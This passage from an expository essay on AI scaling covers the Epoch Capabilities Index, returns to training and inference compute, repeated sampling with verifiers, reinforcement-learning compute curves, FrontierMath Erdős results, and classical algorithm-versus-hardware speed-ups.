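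A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all known scores at once. Ho's team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model that was never tested on a hard benchmark can still be compared with one that was, provided other models' scores link that benchmark to those the first model was tested on. The scores alone do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch fixes these by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

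Neither the original method nor the present one uses training compute as an input, so any relation between compute and the score is an empirical finding, not a result of how the score is calculated.

Two language models with the same ECI can have quite different strengths. Ho's team found that their statistical model explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Its errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse at working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted at locating photographs.

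### How the score rises with training compute

Ho and colleagues then found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by the same factor adds about the same amount of capability each time. They wrote the relation as C_m = k ln F + b, where F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b reflects the quality of the method.

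To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but not in method. They used three families of Meta's openly released Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They could not explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 was so low.

Twelve models is a small sample, and the estimate depends heavily on the slope. A developer who kept GPT-4's methods would have needed about 190 times its training compute to reach GPT-5's score with a slope of 0.20, and about 6,300 times with a slope of 0.12. The Llama families may also understate the gains from compute. Models in one family share their training data, so most of the extra compute went into making the model larger, and the Chinchilla formula predicts a better result when the data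 grows too.

Ho's team also fitted one line through all models with known compute, regardless of method, and got a steeper slope of 0.22. They thought this was too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the benefit of better methods.

The same problem probably affects the estimate that economists now use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found a slope of roughly 6.5 for ECI against the natural logarithm of compute across models, or 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute and 15 per tenfold increase. If this slope is too high by the same proportion as Ho's 0.22, the true slope is about 5, or 3.4 points per doubling and 11 per tenfold increase.

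Cunningham and colleagues call 6.5 an elasticity, but a 1 percent increase in compute is very unlikely to make a model 6.5 percent more capable in any ordinary sense. The figure depends on their definition of capability as e^ECI, under which each additional ECI point multiplies capability by 2.7. If they had used e^(ECI/10), the same data would give an elasticity of 0.65. They acknowledge this, and the choice makes no difference in their economic model because another term changes to compensate. But because the figure depends on the definition, 6.5 can't be used as the exponent a in p = h^a to conclude that returns to hardware are hugely superlinear.

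### What an ECI point means

Like IQ, the ECI has no true zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

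If that correspondence held for gains from training compute, a tenfold increase in compute worth 15 points would double the time horizon three times, making it eight times as long. Ho's team fitted the relation directly and found the time horizon proportional to e^(3.69 C_m). Combined with their slope of 0.168, this implies that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, or about fourfold for a tenfold increase. The two calculations suggest an elasticity between 0.6 and 0.9.

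| Measure | Effect of doubling training compute | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, starting from Chinchilla's | −1.3% | −4% |
| Excess loss, with Hoffmann's exponents | −10% | −30% |
| ECI, slope of 6.5 | +4.5 points | +15 points |
| ECI, slope of 5 | +3.4 points | +11 points |
| Time horizon, elasticity of 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.5 to 1.9 times | 4 to 8 times |

On this evidence, adding training compute reduces a model's total loss very little, but the length of tasks the model can do grows only slightly less than in proportion to compute.

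The last row is the least certain. Ho's relation between capability and time horizon comes from models that differed in many ways besides compute, including how long they reasoned before answering. A model that gained 5 ECI points from a larger training run alone might not manage tasks twice as long. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, in which a program can often check whether the result is correct.

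All of these conversions share the weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers can train specifically for well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of openly released models do so more aggressively. Ho's team checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with those whose results they don't. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate training for tests, but it cannot show whether a one-point gain in ECI means as much improvement in office work as on benchmarks.

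### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The formula behind the ECI assumes that scores rise smoothly with capability. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities arrive abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was multi-digit arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply.

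If AGI were like this, adding a modest amount of hardware could give a system abilities that nobody had tested for. These would be examples of the new tasks that AI Impacts suggested investigating.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, will answer correctly 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy per token, it will answer correctly 17 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, 59 percent of the time. A steady rise in accuracy per token can therefore look like a jump in the score. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit instead, the arithmetic curves became much smoother. They also tested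 small models on more questions and found that they did slightly better than chance, where earlier tests had recorded zero.

This explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters. Users often care about strict metrics, because someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from four correct digits out of five, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The reply does help with prediction, since a developer who tracks accuracy per token can detect improvement before the strict score moves.

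Later work has complicated both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even with a metric that gave partial credit. Some thresholds therefore remain when the metric changes. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that reported jumps faded as models had more practice on the kind of task in the test. Smaller models may have seemed to lack an ability partly because they were unfamiliar with the form of the questions.

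The slopes in the ECI also explain why scores rise more abruptly on some benchmarks than on others. Going from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI takes 13 ECI points, which at 6.5 points per unit of ln F requires about seven times the compute. The same rise in score on WeirdML requires about 200 times the compute. A researcher who tested one new model for each tenfold increase in compute would see a jump on ARC-AGI and a gradual rise on WeirdML. Progress on a benchmark is hardest to forecast before scores begin to rise, since models that differ considerably in capability all score near zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

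### Larger training runs and the models of 2025 and 2026

Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. In practice, developers of leading models also make many other changes, particularly in post-training, the work they do on a model after pre-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

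GPT-5 is the clearest case of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting more from post-training a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run. In Ho's data, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. At the average Llama slope, a gain that large would take about 28 times the compute with the same methods. Some of the gap comes from computing done after training, because GPT-5 thought at length about each question, which GPT-4.5 was not built to do.

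xAI's Grok 4 provides a second comparison. It came out about a month before GPT-5 and, on the estimate of Ho and colleagues, used about five times as much training compute. Its score was 2.51, slightly below GPT-5's. The same slope would have put a model with five times the compute 0.27 ahead. Compute estimates for both models rely on outside guesswork, but they would have to be very wrong to restore a simple relation between the size of the training run and the score.

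Larger training runs still appear to have mattered. Ho's team found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year over the whole period studied, and that better methods accounted for about 0.3 of this, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.5. That would leave about 0.25 a year for larger training runs. Applying the Llama slope to fourfold annual growth in compute gives a similar figure, 0.23. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team calculated the contribution of methods as the improvement that compute did not explain.

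The share of progress due to compute has probably fallen since. In Ho's data, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. If training compute kept growing at the same fourfold rate, it would explain about two thirds of the earlier progress and one third of the later progress. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models. The date of the change is uncertain, though, and when the team tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

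An international panel led by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reached a similar judgement without trying to calculate shares. Their *International AI Safety Report* found that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more compute to produce each answer, and that more compute for initial training still helped.

Outsiders can hardly do this calculation for the models of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute since 2024, and noted that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain unpublished. They report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 ECI points above its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. On their slope, a training run with about 12 times the compute could explain the whole gain, while the lower slope would require 25 times. Without a figure for either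 model's training compute, outsiders cannot check whether the actual increase was that large.

Developers also use only a small part of their hardware for final training runs. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham's team, estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Many of the better methods come from those experiments. A company with ten times the chips can try more ideas as well as train a larger model, so some of the progress that Ho's formula assigns to methods also depended on hardware.

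## Giving a trained model more compute to think

A language model's parameters stop changing after training, but its owner can still choose how much computation it does on each question. Researchers call raising that amount inference scaling. It is the closest existing match to the experiment AI Impacts described, because the system stays the same and only its hardware budget changes, as when a chess engine gets a faster processor.

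A trained model can use extra compute to reason for longer, with each step building on earlier ones. It can also make many separate attempts at the same question, from which a person or a program picks one answer. Or several agents, which are models that act through tools such as a text editor, can work together. More chips can run separate attempts at the same time, but a longer chain of reasoning takes longer to finish unless the hardware gets faster.

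### Longer reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer. Ord measured both slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* On the second chart, using 100 times the compute to answer raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent. He found almost the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

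Accuracy rose in close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so, as Ord pointed out, steady gains require exponential growth in the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points, and each doubling about 9. Over the whole range, correct answers became four times as common and wrong answers a quarter as common, so the elasticity was about 0.3 for success and −0.3 for error. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, and Ord took the straight line to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Some models level off below 80 percent or improve more slowly.

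Estimates of what this costs have been unreliable. In April 2025, Ord reported that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had raised its estimate for OpenAI's o3 at a low setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle. He presumed that the estimate for the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. Multiplying both costs by ten moves the curve sideways without changing its slope, but it matters a lot when comparing the model's cost with a person's.

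A model also has to learn to use the extra time. Ord (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier Claude model that he took to be its starting point before reasoning training. The training improved accuracy somewhat at the same answer length, and it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. On three benchmarks, Ord attributed 82, 63 and 92 percent of the total gain to the extra compute used for longer reasoning.

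### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with chance p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

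If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of success while that chance is still small, an elasticity close to 1. Reaching a 50 percent chance of at least one success takes about 0.7/p attempts, and a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p. In principle, a model can therefore solve a problem that it gets right one time in a million, but only if someone can pay for a million attempts.

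Real benchmarks show lower returns than this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct try to fix each fault in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, up to 250 times. It fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent at least once in 250 attempts. If every fault had had a 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them. The faults evidently differed greatly in difficulty, and repeated attempts add little when a fault is easy or nearly impossible. With 250 times the compute, the model fixed 3.5 times as many faults, an elasticity of 0.23.

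The elasticity was higher for a model that solved almost no problems with one attempt. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000, an elasticity of 0.64. The Pythia models, which Brown's team thought had been trained on less code, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that the fraction of problems solved after k attempts, c, often roughly follows log c = a·k^b, where a and b are both negative. Log c therefore follows a power law in k, although the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to how p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, varies among problems. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average fraction still unsolved after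 k attempts would be the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). Going from 100 attempts to 200 would then only about halve the failures, and if more problems had p near zero, the failures would fall more slowly.

Correlated attempts have the same effect on a single problem. For example, a model might have an 80 percent chance of misreading a task and so failing every attempt, and otherwise succeed on half its attempts. Its average success rate is then 10 percent. With twenty independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent. Here it is only about 20 percent, and more attempts cannot raise it above that.

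Training can make a model's attempts more alike. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then compared 16 answers per question from before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On most benchmarks, especially in mathematics, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model could rarely solve, training raised both success rates, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024.

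### Picking out the right answer

Someone who has 1,000 answers, only one of them correct, still has to find the correct one. Software tests and proof checkers can do this automatically for some tasks. Brown and colleagues also studied mathematics word problems, for which users would have no such tool. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 attempts and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. The researchers then tried to choose an answer without the answer key, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the best share of problems answered correctly this way rose from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

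Taking a vote among a model's answers fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

An imperfect checker imposes a different limit. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

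p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If an attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct (p) and a wrong attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing the check (f), the accepted answer is correct only about half the time, however many attempts are made. Lowering f to 0.1 percent raises this to 91 percent. Accepted answers are less reliable on harder problems, because p falls and f may not fall with it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier findings that wrong programs that pass their tests limit repeated sampling in this way, and that the best number of attempts is often small. It also cites a fitted rule for dividing compute between writing solutions and having a model check them, under which a user with ten times the compute should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks.

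Repeated attempts help most in programming and formal mathematics, where each attempt can be tested. A system could write a thousand ten-year business strategies, but nobody could test them all.

Where a checker does exist, repeated attempts can replace some of the compute used to train a larger model, as search replaced training in Hex. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the software faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51. The advantage of repeated attempts depended on the task. With equal compute, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model solved more word problems than its 70-billion-parameter one, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contests.

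### Open mathematics problems at different budgets

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turns 68 conjectures from a collection of them into a benchmark for Epoch AI. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of those still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that software can verify every step. Solutions can therefore be checked almost perfectly, even though the problems had no known answer.

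Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, costing $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A pricing error allowed a small comparison between budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of an older model, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. During this run Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, which did not count towards its score. Nearly doubling the budget per attempt therefore raised the number solved from two to three, although Astra's budget display was wrong and might have affected how it paced its work.

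Adamczewski and Bloom also report attempts by Astra with larger budgets and different agent setups. The table covers every completed attempt, including those in the benchmark run, but omits seven unsolved conjectures that had fewer than two completed attempts.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
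| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

In total, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. It thus solved 2.5 times as many conjectures with eleven times the spending, an elasticity of about 0.4. This figure is rough because Epoch did not vary the budget systematically and part of the money went on solving conjectures that Astra had already solved.

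Success rates varied as widely across conjectures as they did across software faults. Astra never solved most of the conjectures and solved two every time, though about three failures per conjecture are too few to distinguish a hopeless problem from a difficult one. If the true chance of success were one in three, three attempts would all fail 30 percent of the time. Some successful attempts also used the same argument as others, and repeating an argument is of little use on a conjecture where it fails. On a first examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments and that the two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

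Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by anyone, with or without AI, as of 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page does not give costs for the outside solutions, so they cannot extend Astra's curve, but they show that some conjectures Astra had failed to solve could be solved.

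Writing a proof in Lean so that it can be checked adds to the expense. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

There is much less evidence on several agents working together. Astra could delegate work to subagents, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that an agent with this ability was no more accurate than a simple one on a related benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. Delegation might help more on work that divides into separate parts, such as writing a large program. A fair test would give the single agent as much compute as the whole team, because otherwise the team could do better just by using more.

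### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single AI chip) to study how the returns change as compute increases.

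They trained models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved similar problems kept out of training. Their results fit the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the rate before it, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison the team measured a B of 2.01 for its best method. With B = 2, the model has made 50 percent of the possible gain at C_mid, 80 percent at twice that compute, 94 percent at four times and 99 percent at ten times. After that, more hardware for the same training can add only the remaining 1 percent.

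The ceiling can be well below perfect accuracy. With the best method, a model with 8 billion parameters had a ceiling of 61 percent, so on average it would still fail 39 percent of its attempts at similar problems however long training continued. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half, which suggests that developers can detect a low ceiling before paying for the training needed to reach it. Cheng and colleagues later found that the reliability of such curves varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

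Khatri's team found ways to raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling of an earlier method from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final success rate. A much larger model passed the small one's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. The flat part of the curve therefore applies to one model trained in one way, and a developer with more hardware could train a bigger model.

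Ord's criticism is that accuracy rises slowly with reinforcement learning compute even before the curve flattens. On OpenAI's other o1 chart, 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the slope for thinking time. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times the thinking time. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 is consistent with his estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He also found that o3, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens.

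These gains took little extra compute at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. In Ord's example, where pre-training uses 1 unit of compute, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold from 1 to 10 percent of that amount raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or only 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, as was apparently the case for xAI's Grok 4 by July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Each generation of GPT models was trained with about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Ord estimated that matching one such jump would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. That estimate combines several rough exchange rates, including one from Jones's work on Hex, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

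### How long the cost of thinking lasts

Ord concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer thinking. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of longer thinking recurs with every answer. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens to reach a certain accuracy therefore costs 30 times as much to use at that accuracy, no matter how many customers it has.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this cost falls quickly. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about a factor of three, but it did so in just eight months. Epoch roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls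 by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

Epoch also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts whose original versions had no numbers on the compute axis. In Khatri's experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, so OpenAI could have improved considerably on the early curves. Epoch agreed that when a model can already do a task, letting it think longer is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by enabling them to use longer outputs.

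Ord's and Epoch's positions on cost are mostly compatible, because Ord was describing the newest abilities and Epoch the price of older ones. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast and that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Epoch warned that the trend it found might partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

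Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out another difficulty in Ord's argument. Models now use more compute per task partly because they take on larger tasks, as a person needs more hours for a report than for an email. If compute grows only in proportion to the length of the task, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably did not come from inference scaling that will soon become too expensive. But in Ord's reading of the METR data, the hourly cost rose steeply as models approached the limit of their abilities, which gives some reason for concern.

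In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord said that he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so progress in 2026 does little to test his view. He thought that adding compute might become about half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, but said that somebody might find a new way to use compute.

If the first system to match a human professional cost 100 times as much as the human, and the cost of that performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, AI would cost the same as the human in about two to three years. But much of that fall would come from better methods and cheaper chips, and the return on giving the original system more hardware could stay as poor as it was at release.

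## Better algorithms against faster machines in classical computing

Researchers can measure the gain from better software by running old and new programs on the same machine, and the gain from faster hardware by running the same program on old and new machines. Replacing both at once shows only the combined gain. Researchers have made many of these separate comparisons in classical computing, where programmers write out the procedure for solving a problem instead of training a neural network to find one.

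### Why the gains multiply

Suppose an old machine performs a million steps per second and a new one a billion. Bubble sort, a simple way to put a list of n items in order, takes about n² steps. Merge sort, a better way, takes about n log₂ n. The four combinations then take these times:

| Items in the list | Bubble sort, old machine | Bubble sort, new machine | Merge sort, old machine | Merge sort, new machine |
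|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |
| 1 million | 12 days | 17 minutes | 20 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 billion | 32,000 years | 32 years | 8 hours | 30 seconds |

The new machine runs either program 1,000 times faster. On either machine, merge sort is 50,000 times faster than bubble sort for a million items. Changing both the machine and the algorithm makes the sort 50 million times faster, because merge sort removes most of the steps and the new machine runs the remaining ones faster.

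The gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. The new machine provides ten doublings of speed. Merge sort provides about 7 for a thousand items, 16 for a million and 25 for a billion, so the better algorithm contributes less than the hardware on short lists and much more on long ones. The share of progress due to algorithms therefore depends on the size of the problems.

Real machines also suit some programs better than others. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers on old and new machines. SAT solvers are programs that search for true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet a list of logical conditions. The researchers ran six solvers on 200 problems each, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table shows the average results for the three solvers of each generation.

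| Problems solved out of 200 | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did somewhat better than old solvers on the new one, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Moving to the new computer added 97 solved problems for the new solvers and 27 for the old ones. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 went from 77 to 195. The researchers warned that another set of problems might give different results. The number of problems solved also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to speed.

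### Grace's six domains

Few fields have tests this complete. For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected competition results, record lists and published speed-ups. She often had to estimate the software gain by subtracting a rough figure for hardware from the total improvement. She counted chess and Go as one domain.

| Problem | How Grace measured progress | What she found |
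|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Best times on industrial and handcrafted problems that recurred in competitions, 2007–2011 | About 19% less time each year |
| Chess | Rating lists | About 50 Elo a year over four decades, roughly half from hardware |
| Go | Handicap matches and online ratings | About one handicap stone a year over three decades, roughly half from hardware |
| Physics simulation | Published accounts of speed-ups | Roughly half from hardware |
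| Factoring large numbers | Size of the largest number factored | About 5.5 more digits a year, with the split unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) | Successive versions of a commercial solver, CPLEX, apparently on fixed hardware | Speed roughly doubled each year |
| Machine learning | Accuracy on tests of speech, language and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

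Grace summarized gains from algorithms as roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. If this range refers to doublings, algorithms improved performance by a factor of 30 to 1,000 while hardware improved it by a factor of 1,000. AI Impacts gives the same range "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* and has not updated that range for developments since 2013.

The low confidence is reasonable, because many of the records combine gains from algorithms and hardware. The top rating on one Swedish computer chess list jumped in 2008, when the list moved to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger engine took first place. In factoring, the computing effort behind each record rose about 10,000-fold over two decades, so much of the increase in the length of the numbers factored may have come from hardware.

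Grace also warned that people tend to report the problems on which progress was fastest. SAT solving shows how large this effect can be. On problems that recurred in competitions, solvers took an average of 35 percent less time after two years. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had chosen several problems to illustrate fast progress, and the time for one fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of about 16,000, though the hardware he used is unclear. Grace recommended trusting competitions more than examples chosen afterwards.

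The machine learning results also depend on the unit of measurement. Reported accuracy at working out the grammar of sentences rose from 90 percent in 1992 to 93.2 percent in 2008. That gain of only 3.2 points means about a third fewer errors, if the figures are comparable at all.

### The factor of 43,000

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives a much larger figure for algorithms. It describes a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The example came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, and newspapers soon repeated it. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) reports a computer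 scientist's comment that algorithms made hardware's exponential gains "look trivial".

Robert Bixby, who led the solver company Gurobi, presented the measurement behind the Council's figure in his slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The slides compare three versions of the solver CPLEX on the same processor, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. Each version solved a linear program with about 1.6 million variables. A linear program is a planning problem in which costs and limits are all proportional to quantities. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times from first to last. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the Council's figure was probably this result adjusted for a slower processor.

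The factor of 43,000 therefore seems to be a genuine measurement, but of a single problem, which Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose because its speed-up was large. The problem was also enormous for 1988, when nobody would have started a calculation that took 82 years, and the gain from a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem. For a broader class of linear programs, Grace found figures from Bixby showing a speed-up of about 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from hardware. Measured in doublings, algorithms contributed 1.5 times as much as hardware on Grötschel's problem, but only 1.1 times as much on the broader class.

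The 43,000-fold gain also depends on the choice of years. Bixby wrote in 2015 that linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004, so the gain came at the end of an unusually good period. The word "algorithm" is also slightly misleading, because Bixby credited the result in his slides to the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. Programmers had presumably found much better ways to implement it.

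### Solvers over two decades

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the beginning and end of that period on many problems. These are their average speed-ups, with the doublings added:

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Algorithm doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times | 0.7 |
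| Mixed integer programming | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times | 1.3 |

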